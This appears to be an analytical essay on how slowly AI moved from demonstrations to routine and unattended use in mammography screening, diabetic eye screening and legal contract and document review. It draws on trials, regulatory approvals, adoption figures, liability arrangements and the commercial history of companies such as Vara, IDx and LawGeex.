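The clearer gains were in detection and reading workload. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI cut reading work by 44%. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Counting the cancers diagnosed between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers (about 80%) with AI and 5.0 of 6.76 (about 74%) without. If some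 of the extra cancers would never have caused illness, the sensitivity figure overstates the software's benefit. However, Gommers and colleagues found the improvement in invasive cancers and not in in-situ cancers, which have yet to spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomized. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use viewing software from the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It also had what the researchers called a safety net, an alert that prompted radiologists to look again if they judged an image clear but the software rated it highly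 suspicious.

Letting radiologists choose which viewer to use biased the study's comparison. They could see the "normal" tags in their work lists before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations quickly in Vara's software, then switched to their usual program for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The raw cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. After the researchers adjusted for who read each image and how the software had tagged it, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a 17.6% improvement. Further checks gave similar results, but more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment.

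The safety net gives more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women involved had breast cancer. However, of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000, 0.6 were in situ, unlike the Swedish pattern, and the researchers say it will take two to three years of follow-up to tell whether screening is now finding more harmless disease.

Unlike CheXNet, both studies tested software on the patients and equipment of ordinary programmes, and a radiologist read every examination. Screening authorities have responded by adopting AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use it. After Denmark's programme introduced AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and reading work fell by a third.

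### From a second opinion to working alone

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FDA approves CAD for mammograms | First commercial release, for checked use |
| 2010 | Radiologists use CAD on about 74% of US mammograms | Routine checked use |
| 2016 | FDA approves its first AI algorithm for medical images | First commercial release of the newer software, for checked use |
| November 2017 | CheXNet | Demo |
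| 2019 | Vara's software handles its first clinical cases in Germany | Checked use |
| 2022 | Oxipit's ChestLink gains European certification | Authorised for unattended use, normal chest X-rays only |
| September 2026 | Vara gains European certification | Authorised for unattended use, normal screening mammograms only |

The 2016 date comes from a news article that the statistics blog quotes. CAD already had approval, so the article presumably refers to the first deep-learning product. If so, the FDA had approved such a tool before CheXNet existed, and approval for use with human review has not been the slow step in radiology, because the FDA requires assistive tools only to show equivalence to an existing product.

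Permission to work without a radiologist took longer. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays on which it finds nothing wrong and leaves the others to a radiologist. It was certified four to five years after CheXNet. Its task was easier than CheXNet's because it could set aside clearly healthy patients without identifying anyone's disease.

Vara announced its certificate on 2 September 2026. The certificate lets the software report examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination, and the certificate covers only organised screening of women without symptoms. Around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so even this limited permission could spare radiologists much of the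 reading.

Vara credits the certificate more to its monitoring system than to its model's accuracy. The system tracks each site's equipment, detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full human reading if any of them moves outside set limits. This addresses the problem Zech and colleagues identified, since a new machine or a different population can change the software's accuracy after approval.

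There is less evidence for letting the software work alone than for using it beside a radiologist. PRAIM, the study Vara cites, tested AI-supported reading, and Vara's chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have come back for tests. However, 45 cancers that radiologists found in images the software had tagged as normal would have been missed, about one for every 5,800 such images.

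A Norwegian analysis had a similar result with a different trade-off. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that AI triage of 30,724 stored examinations would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Both analyses were simulations on images that radiologists had already read.

Screening programmes don't have to use the new permission, and Vara does not expect any to start at once, because national screening guidelines come first. Its software is already widely used with human checking. Vara puts its share of Germany's organised screening at more than 60%, though The Next Web found company documents that gave "more than 50%" and "roughly 50%". Authorisation for unattended use came about seven years after the first clinical cases, and it is still unknown when a mammogram in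 routine care will first go unread by any person.

Software that writes the report is further from deployment. In June 2026, the FDA gave Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, an Aidoc tool that drafts report text from a chest X-ray (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives a maker closer contact with the regulator during review but does not permit sales. Even after clearance, First Read would produce a preliminary draft for a radiologist.

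### What holds unattended reading back

Most products look for one finding in one kind of image, such as nodules on a chest scan. A radiologist looking at the same scan is expected to notice anything that matters, including things nobody asked about. Covering a day's work would take dozens of separate models, each with its own error rate. According to *Works in Progress*, about 60% of the products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans American hospitals perform. Few products cover the rest because rarer scans give developers fewer examples to train models on.

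False alarms use up some of the time saved. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging and co-authored CheXNet, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each flag is real.

American regulation is stricter about software that works without a doctor. The maker must show that the program will reject images it cannot handle, such as blurred ones or those from an unusual scanner. There is a good argument for this difference, because a defect in unsupervised software could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, while a doctor's mistake affects one at a time. The rule requiring makers to seek new approval after retraining a model is harder to defend on those grounds, and it means that products on sale lag behind the best available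 models. In Europe, the AI Act will add a human oversight requirement for medical devices, but only from August 2028.

Another obstacle is liability when the software is wrong. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and radiologists are frequent defendants. *Works in Progress* quotes contract language that limits cover to "interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". The insurer Berkley sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports would carry the risk itself unless the software's maker took it on, as the maker of the eye-screening program IDx-DR does for clinics that follow its instructions. Liability may be the hardest obstacle to remove, because even if the software becomes more accurate, insurers will need enough claims history to set a price.

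Differences in how countries pay for readings help explain why Europe moved first on mammograms. Swedish and German programmes pay two radiologists to read each image, so software that does part of the second reader's work saves money at once, with a doctor still responsible for every result. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save on. An American clinic can cut reading costs substantially only by making that radiologist faster or by doing without one, and regulators and insurers make it hard to do without one. Where there is no saving, use of the software depends on extra payments like the one Medicare made for CAD.

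American radiologists have taken up AI slowly. According to the article the statistics blog quotes, about 11% used it to interpret images. A 2024 investigation cited by *Works in Progress* estimated that 48% used AI in their practice, but that figure covers any use, so the two can't be compared to measure growth. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI reported a high degree of success.

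### More radiologists, and better paid

The number of US radiologists rose by about 7% between 2015, the year before Hinton's warning, and 2019. In 2025 there were 1,208 training posts, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average that year, the second-highest average of any medical specialty and 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by a little over a third in that decade, so the real gain was much smaller, but there is no sign of the fall in pay that would follow if software were replacing radiologists.

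Demand for scans has grown faster than the supply of radiologists. Imaging Technology News cites research by the Neiman Health Policy Institute showing that the wait for an outpatient scan to be read more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Demand also grew after an earlier round of automation. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Vancouver hospital found its radiologists 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Doctors responded to the faster service by ordering more scans. Use of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs. If AI makes reading scans cheaper, doctors may again order more of them, which would use up part of the saving.

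*Works in Progress* also argues that reading is a minor part of the job, citing a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals who spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, teaching, and talking to other doctors and patients. One reader commented that the average is misleading because much of the remaining time went on teaching and interventional radiology, in which doctors use live images to guide instruments through the body, and many radiologists do neither. The study also counted meals and personal time as part of the working day. Jeff Chang, a radiologist who co-founded the reporting-software company Rad AI, told Imaging Technology News that reporting alone used to take 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day.

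Chang sells software that shortens reporting and may have counted time spent looking at images as reporting, so that figure is probably too high for the profession as a whole. But the objection is a good one, because a radiologist who neither teaches nor operates probably spends most of the day reading and reporting, which is the work the software is designed for. Radiologists' job security therefore depends less on the variety of their work than the essay suggests, and more on rising demand and the rule that a doctor must sign the report.

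## Screening eyes for diabetic damage without a doctor

On 11 April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to examine photographs of the retina and tell a clinic whether to refer the patient, with no clinician interpreting the pictures. This was the first time the agency had given an AI system that permission in any field of medicine, and it created the one exception in the United States to the rule that a doctor must read the image. A chest X-ray product did not gain similar permission in Europe until 2022. The US authorisation did not lead to wide use. In a large set of American patient records from 2021 to 2023, fewer than one in a thousand people with diabetes had such a test.

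### The task

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or close up, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year. Treatment works best at an early stage, so doctors recommend a check every year. Estimates of the share of American patients who are checked that often range from under half to under two-thirds.

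The check needs only a photograph of the retina. A trained grader looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, then rates the eye on a scale from no damage through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative, the stage at which fragile new vessels grow. People with no damage or mild damage come back in a year, while those with worse damage, or with swelling near the centre of the retina, see an eye specialist. Because the grader only has to choose between these two outcomes, the job is much narrower than reading a chest X-ray.

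### Google's test on stored photographs

In November 2016, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google published *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*. They trained a network on 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded by three to seven eye doctors. They tested it on 9,963 new images from American screening sites and 1,748 from French hospitals, using the majority grade of seven or eight eye specialists as the correct answer.

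The network gives each image a probability of disease, and its designers choose the threshold above which the patient should see a specialist. On the American images, a lower threshold caught 97.5% of cases and cleared 93.4% of images without disease, while a higher one caught 90.3% and cleared 98.1%. About 7.8% of the images showed disease, so per 1,000 images the lower threshold would miss 2 of 78 cases and raise 61 false alarms, and the higher one would miss 8 and raise 18.

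Google's team called this "human specialist level", according to the MIT Technology Review report *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. But the test was easier than clinical use would be. The specialists judged the same photographs as the network, so neither was penalized for missing damage outside the frame. The scores also cover only the images the specialists considered fully gradable, about 88% of the American collection. Gulshan and colleagues said further research was needed to establish whether clinics could use the network and whether it would benefit patients.

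### The trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR came from an older line of research, with publications going back almost two decades. It has a separate detector for each kind of damage, whereas Google's network learned on its own which features mattered. IDx-DR's developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. One program first checks whether the photographs are good enough to use, and after the detectors run, another algorithm combines their results into one answer.

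From January to July 2017, the company tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Staff at the practices took the pictures for the software, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded a better set taken by a certified photographer. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor kept the software locked, so the company could neither change it nor see the results early. Halfway through, the researchers began recruiting patients with high blood sugar to make sure they had enough cases of eye disease.

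Both the software and the specialists reached an answer for 819 patients.

| | Specialists found more than mild damage | Specialists found mild damage or none |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR said to refer | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR said not to refer | 25 | 556 |

The software had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%, or 87.2% and 90.7% after adjusting for the extra high-risk patients. The goals set with the FDA were 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, below the goal, but the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. The software flagged all 16 patients with proliferative disease, so most of the misses were milder cases.

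IDx-DR's 87% sensitivity is lower than Google's 97.5%, but its trial used a harder reference standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors who looked directly into the eye found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that this kind of photographic grading finds. The trial did not compare the software with such doctors.

IDx applied to the FDA on 12 January 2018 and received a decision three months later. Review after the trial took very little of the total time.

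### Limits and liability

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reprints, fixes who may have the test and how:

- The patient must be an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The maker's current instructions, in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, also exclude people who are pregnant or who report symptoms such as blurred vision.
- The clinic must submit two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. They must come from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400.
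- If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. The operator tries again, then widens the pupils with eye drops. A patient who still has no result should see an eye specialist.

Because of these limits, the trial could measure the error rate for almost exactly the patients and pictures the product would be used on. The limits also send every doubtful case to a person, which matters because an unusable photograph can be a sign of eye disease. Of the 33 trial patients for whom the software gave no result, 10 had more than mild retinopathy.

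Software that looks only for diabetic damage can miss other eye diseases. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* entry for this type of device lists one adverse event report, from 2025, and it concerns glaucoma. A single report does not establish that the software was at fault, but glaucoma is the disease the label specifically warns about.

Clinics also needed to know who would be liable for a mistake. Under the maker's contracts, the company is liable, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The company probably had to accept liability, because a family doctor who cannot grade a retinal photograph cannot catch the software's errors and has little reason to buy a test that makes them the doctor's fault. The company also knew the software's error rate from the trial and could accept liability only for patients within the limits. Radiology software handles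 a much wider range of images, and some malpractice insurers exclude AI readings altogether.

The clinic still has to tell patients about the result and send them to a specialist when the software says so.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's system, which had European clearance that also covered Thailand, could in principle answer within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) made visits over eight months to 11 clinics that tried the system, to observe and interview the nurses.

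The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set a quality threshold to protect accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses resented the rejections most when they could see no disease in the picture, and some spent time retaking or editing images. The pictures also had to be uploaded for analysis, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning while the clinic screened ten people in two hours.

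Some of it went well. Nurses could refer patients with positive results at once, and the lead researcher described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool. The researchers also changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed images the system could not grade, alongside the patient's records, before anyone ordered a referral (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

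*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system was 94.7% accurate on sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, so accuracy was not the main problem. Retina specialists re-read every image as a precaution, so the system was used under supervision.

Pictures also failed often in the American trial of IDx-DR, but the staff had time to retake them. In that trial, 35% of patients needed more than one attempt and 24% needed eye drops. Only 4% ended without a result, but that figure counts patients after as many as six attempts, while the Thai figure counts images. Ordinary American practices may do worse than the trial. MDedge reported a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics, where trained photographers took them.

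### Permission without many users

The FDA decision that first allowed IDx-DR to be sold in the US also allowed it to be used unattended. Mammogram software was in routine use, with people checking its results, years before any of it could work alone. Routine use and permission for unattended use are separate milestones, and a product can reach either without the other.

| Event in the United States | Date | Time since authorisation |
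|---|---|---|
| Billing code for automated retinal reading takes effect | January 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| Medicare sets a national price | January 2022 | 3 years 9 months |
| End of the last year with a published rate of use | December 2023 | 5 years 8 months |
| Routine use | Not reached by the last count | More than 5 years 8 months |

The billing code, 92229, lets clinics charge insurers for the test and researchers count its use. In *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found 15,097 uses between January 2021 and June 2023 in a database that they estimate holds about 40% of American claims. That suggests about 38,000 tests nationally. The United States has over thirty million people with diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, so the tests would have reached about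 0.1% of them.

A study of patient records from 62 healthcare organisations found nearly the same share. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports that 3,440 patients, or 0.09% of those with diabetes, had the automated test from 2021 to 2023.

The two studies differ on growth. Wu and colleagues describe use as rising exponentially, but in the patient records it stayed flat, at 58 tests per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Both could be right if new clinics outside those 62 organisations were taking up the test. More than 80% of the patients in the records who had the test lived in the South, which suggests a few enthusiastic health systems accounted for most of the use.

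No comparable national count covers 2025 or 2026. By mid-2026 three companies had FDA clearance: Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx, whose product is now called LumineticsCore), Eyenuk and AEYE Health. KFF Health News reported that the three had sold systems to hundreds of practices, fewer than the 1,000 clinics Digital Diagnostics alone claims. In 2026, AEYE Health expanded a version that works inside Epic, a widely used patient records system, and delivers a result in under a minute, according to Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*. That removes one obstacle, but the announcement did not include patient numbers.

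Google is still not on the FDA's list, so the lag from the 2016 paper to American authorisation is at least nine and a half years. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports more than 200,000 patients screened in other countries.

### Why clinics were slow

The test earns a practice little money. AAFP's *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* gives the camera's price as $15,000 to $22,000, and Medicare's national rate for the test in 2023 was $45.75, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. At that rate, a practice would need about 330 to 480 tests to cover the camera, before paying its staff or the software company.

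Most primary care practices also had no retinal camera. In the patient records that Hutton describes, at most 7,400 patients in five years had photographs that a person read remotely, only about twice the number who had the automated test in three years. IDx-DR replaced the human reader in remote screening, which American clinics had barely adopted, so they had to buy the camera and the rest of the setup as well as the software.

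Patients benefit when a clinic makes that change. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated test on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor.

England's national programme already screens 2.2 million people a year, and up to three human graders look at each set of photographs. Researchers tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 visits from that programme. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy patients, so the best would cut human grading by 77% and the worst by 26%. Retinal Physician estimates that automation could save £8 million to £10 million a year, which is small for a national health service and gives the programme little reason to hurry.

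Scotland is the exception among national programmes in Europe, having adopted automated triage in 2011. If nobody reads the images its software clears, unattended use began there seven years before the American authorisation. Use is not yet widespread elsewhere. The UK's screening committee found that most commercial systems have not been trialled in working programmes or compared across diverse populations. In surveys, patients and staff supported AI screening on condition that people continued to oversee it.

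## Reviewing contracts and legal documents

Before a company signs a contract that another company has drafted, someone has to check it for risky, unusual or missing terms. Much of this work involves non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), short contracts in which businesses promise to keep each other's information secret. In February 2018 an Israeli company, LawGeex, announced that its software had beaten experienced lawyers at reviewing NDAs. LawGeex had already been selling NDA reviews for at least 16 months, so the product came before the famous demonstration. The reviews were still not unattended in June 2026, when the company's founders had a lawyer sign off on every contract.

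### On sale before the test

Noory Bechor, a commercial lawyer, and Ilan Admon founded LawGeex in 2014. Its first product, a free checker for home leases, launched on 10 February, according to an early post on the company's blog. The post omits the year, but it was almost certainly 2015, because Abramowitz (2015), in *More Evidence That Software Is Eating The Legal Industry*, described running a new apartment lease through the service that June. The program compared a lease with thousands of similar documents and listed what was standard, unusual or missing, but did not advise users whether to sign.

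By April 2016 LawGeex covered more than 20 types of contract and returned a report within 24 hours, according to Globes' *Contract review platform co LawGeex raises $2.5m*. The company said it combined machine learning, crowdsourcing and the knowledge of expert lawyers, and the long wait suggests that people did part of the work. That October, Artificial Lawyer's *AI for the People* (2016) listed monthly prices of $79 for two contracts and $199 for six, and the service covered NDAs.

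The lease checker counts as both the first working demo and the first release, because strangers could upload documents the software had never seen. The 2018 test came three years later and measured a product customers were already using.

### Twenty lawyers and five contracts

LawGeex's *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018) reports a test in which 20 US-trained lawyers and the company's software reviewed the same five NDAs, 153 paragraphs in all. The software had trained on tens of thousands of NDAs but not on these five, according to the Law Gazette. The lawyers had four hours to identify where the contracts raised any of 30 issues, such as liability for disclosure to third parties. Law professors helped choose the issues, and an independent lawyer, Christopher Ray, graded the answers.

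LawGeex's software scored 94% for accuracy in reviewing NDAs, and the lawyers averaged 85%. These scores are F-measures, which combine precision and recall, and the Stanford researchers used the same measure for CheXNet. Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) explains that recall, the share of real issues found, is not enough on its own because a reviewer could get full marks by flagging every issue everywhere. If the software's precision and recall were equal, it missed about 6 in every 100 issues, and about 6 in every 100 of its flags were wrong. At that rate, it would miss about one issue in a contract that raised 15 of the 30 issues.

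The lawyers' scores varied widely around the average, and the worst scored 67%. LawGeex reported that the best matched the software at 94%, while Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* gave the top two lawyers 95%. The difference in speed is clearer, with the software taking 26 seconds and the average lawyer 92 minutes.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the study, thought it understated the software's advantage because the lawyers had no distractions, unlike lawyers at work. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, thought the conditions were a worst case for the humans. In *Automated Review of Contracts* (Adams on Contract Drafting), he wrote that a careful company would give its reviewers a checklist, while these lawyers had only their experience. The Law Gazette's account conflicts with his, reporting that the lawyers worked from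 the list of 30 issues. Adams later ran a division of LegalSifter, a LawGeex competitor.

His other objections hold either way. The issues were broad. For example, the software had to notice that a contract restricted soliciting the other side's staff, but whether the restriction also covers hiring them can matter more to the company that signs. The list of issues was also fixed in advance, so the software could not lose marks for missing any other problem. NDAs are unusually repetitive too, so results on them are a poor guide to how the software would perform on longer contracts.

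The test covered only spotting issues, not rewriting clauses, deciding which risks the client could accept, or persuading the other side to agree to changes. LawGeex tested its own product on only five contracts, although it brought in outsiders to mark the answers. The company told the Law Gazette that its technology could not currently be used as "a standalone tool".

### What became of LawGeex

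Two months after the study, LawGeex (2018) announced another $12 million in funding, and a further $20 million followed in April 2020. But Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex* (2022) reports that the company's large customers also wanted people to check the results and help write playbooks, the rules that set out which terms a company will accept. LawGeex hired staff to do this and obtained a special licence in Utah, because the work counts as practising law. Each new customer then meant more work for its staff, which is a problem for a company whose investors expect the profits of a software business.

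In September 2022 LawGeex split in two. The original business kept the large customers, a new one called Superlegal took the small ones, and about a third of the staff left. Bechor said the original business was profitable, but a year later it no longer existed. LegalSifter bought a group of its customers that it described as dozens of companies, 17 of them among the world's 2,000 largest (LegalSifter, 2023). Robin AI, a British start-up, bought another part, whose customers included UBS and Pepsi, according to FinSMEs. So after more than eight years and about $45 million of investment, the most famous contract-reviewing software had dozens of large customers.

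Robin AI went up for a distressed sale after failing to raise money, despite annual recurring revenue of $10 million, according to Legal IT Insider's *Scissero’s acquisition of Robin AI*. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026) reports that Microsoft then hired at least 18 of the company's former employees.

Superlegal survived, and Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Founders Launch Superlegal NewMod Firm* (2026) reports that Bechor and Admon have added a regulated law firm in Utah for construction companies. Superlegal reviews contracts within 24 hours, with prices starting at $117 each, and a licensed attorney approves every one. In 2016 LawGeex charged $33 to $40 a contract. The two services differ too much for a strict comparison, but the founders have moved towards selling a lawyer's approval and using software to lower the price.

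### Ranking documents for lawsuits

Lawyers had met software that beat them at reading before. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Software for this job, known as predictive coding or technology-assisted review, works in a loop:

1. Senior lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not.
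2. The software learns from the sample and scores all the other documents.
3. The lawyers check some of its predictions, correct them and run it again until the two mostly agree.
4. They choose a cut-off score, read the documents above it, and sample those below to see whether anything important is there.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared technology-assisted review with reading every document. It used results from a 2009 evaluation sponsored by a US government standards agency, in which two teams searched 836,165 documents for material on five topics. Law students and professional reviewers had marked samples of the same collection. The technology-assisted searches averaged an F1 of 80%, against 36% for the human reviewers.

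The software-assisted teams' statistically significant advantage over the human reviewers was almost entirely in precision, 84.7% against 31.7%. Their recall was also higher, 76.7% against 59.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant, and on one topic the humans did just as well overall. Some of the human errors were hard to excuse, such as when a professional reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction passed over an email whose writer expected to be shredding until 11 a.m. Cormack had worked on one of the two systems, so this was another case of developers evaluating their own work, although the evaluation's organisers had decided which answers were correct.

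Many lawyers still waited for a judge to approve predictive coding. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck did so on 24 February 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million documents. He wrote that this appeared to be the first such approval. Both sides had accepted the method in principle but disagreed about how to use it. The defendant wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at $5 each. Reviewing all three million at that price would have cost $15 million. Peck refused to set a limit before seeing how many relevant documents it would miss.

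The ruling matters for the dates because it allowed a form of unattended use. Lawyers read the documents the software ranked highly, but no one read most of the rest. The plan in *Da Silva Moore* was to check a random sample of 2,399 rejected documents. In the 2009 evaluation, one team's reviewers had looked at an average of 1.7% of the collection per topic. As with mammograms and eye photographs, people let the software work alone on the cases it set aside. Document review reached that stage only two to three years after the 2009 evaluation, because a court could accept a sample as proof that the search was good enough.

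Predictive coding did not become routine once it was permitted. Nelson (2012), in *ABA Survey Shows Rapid Rise in Predictive Coding*, reported that use among lawyers in the American Bar Association's survey rose from 15% in 2011 to 23% in 2012, but warned that people disagreed about what the term covered. Use was 12% in the American Bar Association's *TECHREPORT 2018* (2018) and 19.2% in its 2022 survey, where 80.6% used keyword searches. These surveys are weak evidence of a trend, because the share of respondents who called themselves unfamiliar with predictive coding was 10% in 2018 and 73% in 2022.

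Specialists use technology-assisted review more. In an e-discovery survey summarised by JD Supra, 60% of law-firm respondents said they regularly used it in 2022. Case size probably explains much of the gap, and was the main reason lawyers gave in 2018 for not using the method. Senior lawyers have to read a few thousand documents to train the software, so it saves nothing in a case that has only a few thousand.

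### Language models arrive

LawGeex and the document-ranking companies each trained software for one job. As with interface sketches, general language models then took over much of the field. Harvey and CoCounsel are assistants that answer questions about documents, summarise them and draft text. Vals AI, which tests AI products, dates Harvey's partnership with the law firm Allen & Overy to February 2023 and CoCounsel's launch to March 2023, three and four months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

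The information company Thomson Reuters agreed in June 2023 to buy Casetext, which made CoCounsel, for $650 million, according to Orrick's *Thomson Reuters Acquires Legal AI Firm Casetext for $650 Million* (2023). The sale closed on 17 August (Holland & Knight, 2023), about five weeks before LegalSifter announced that it had taken over LawGeex's customers.

In February 2025 Vals AI published a test of four legal assistants on work that law firms had supplied. The lawyers used for comparison thought they were doing an ordinary job for a client. The table gives the lawyers' scores and the best AI score on each task.

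| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting information | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |
| Redlining | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |

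The lawyers did much better than the tools at redlining, or marking up a contract with proposed changes, a step the LawGeex test left out. The tools also tended to stop too early. When asked to extract all the text that disclaimed warranties from a contract with three such clauses, every tool found at least one, but none found all three. The results may overstate the tools' performance, because vendors could withdraw from any task before publication and three did. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

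LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports on a second test, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reliable draft on 73.3% of 30 tasks, the best lawyer on 70%, and the lawyers on average on 56.7%. Gemini beat the best lawyer by one task. General models were slightly more reliable than tools built for lawyers, but the main advantage of the legal tools was that they worked within programs such as Microsoft Word. The lawyers and the AI tools made different mistakes. One lawyer wrote a 9% penalty where the instructions said 10%, and every AI tool got a company's details wrong when it had to read them from a screenshot.

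*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tested whether language models could find contradictions in contracts, and concluded that the models lacked the consistency needed for high-stakes legal work. Newer models have since surpassed those used in all three tests, so the results are better evidence of which tasks were hard than of how well current tools do them.

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Having a lawyer responsible for checking the output protects a client only if the lawyer does it, and in this case a search of a legal database would have shown that the decisions did not exist.

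The ABA Journal reports that 30% of lawyers in the American Bar Association's 2024 survey were using AI. The share was 46% at firms of 100 or more lawyers and 18% among lawyers working alone. These figures cover any use, from research to email. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists a Luminance agent for autonomous contract review and a Flank AI agent that it calls an autonomous legal system, but a product description does not show that customers let the software approve contracts alone.

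### The lags

| Task | First public evidence | First release | Unattended use | Latest figure for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | February 2015 (leases) | Same day | Not reached by Superlegal in June 2026, after more than 11 years | No comparable count |
| Ranking documents for lawsuits | 2009 at the latest | By 2011 | February 2012, for documents ranked too low to read | 19.2% of surveyed lawyers, 2022 |
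| General legal assistants | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | February to March 2023 | No dated case | 30% of surveyed lawyers, 2024 (any AI) |

The ChatGPT date is a stand-in, since nobody launched it as a legal demonstration. The 11 years for contract review is a minimum for the people who built the best-known system. Another company may have reached unattended use without announcing it.

### Why lawyers stayed in the loop

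Customers disagree about what a good contract is. One company will accept liability up to the value of the deal and another won't accept any, so software must do more than find the liability clause. LawGeex had to turn each client's preferences into a playbook and then pay people to check the results. Moini (2026), who runs a competing company, points out in *LawGeex's Rise and Fall* that language models have made writing the playbook easier, because they can follow instructions in plain English without the long training that older systems needed. This applies to all such tools, but a client must still decide what its rules are.

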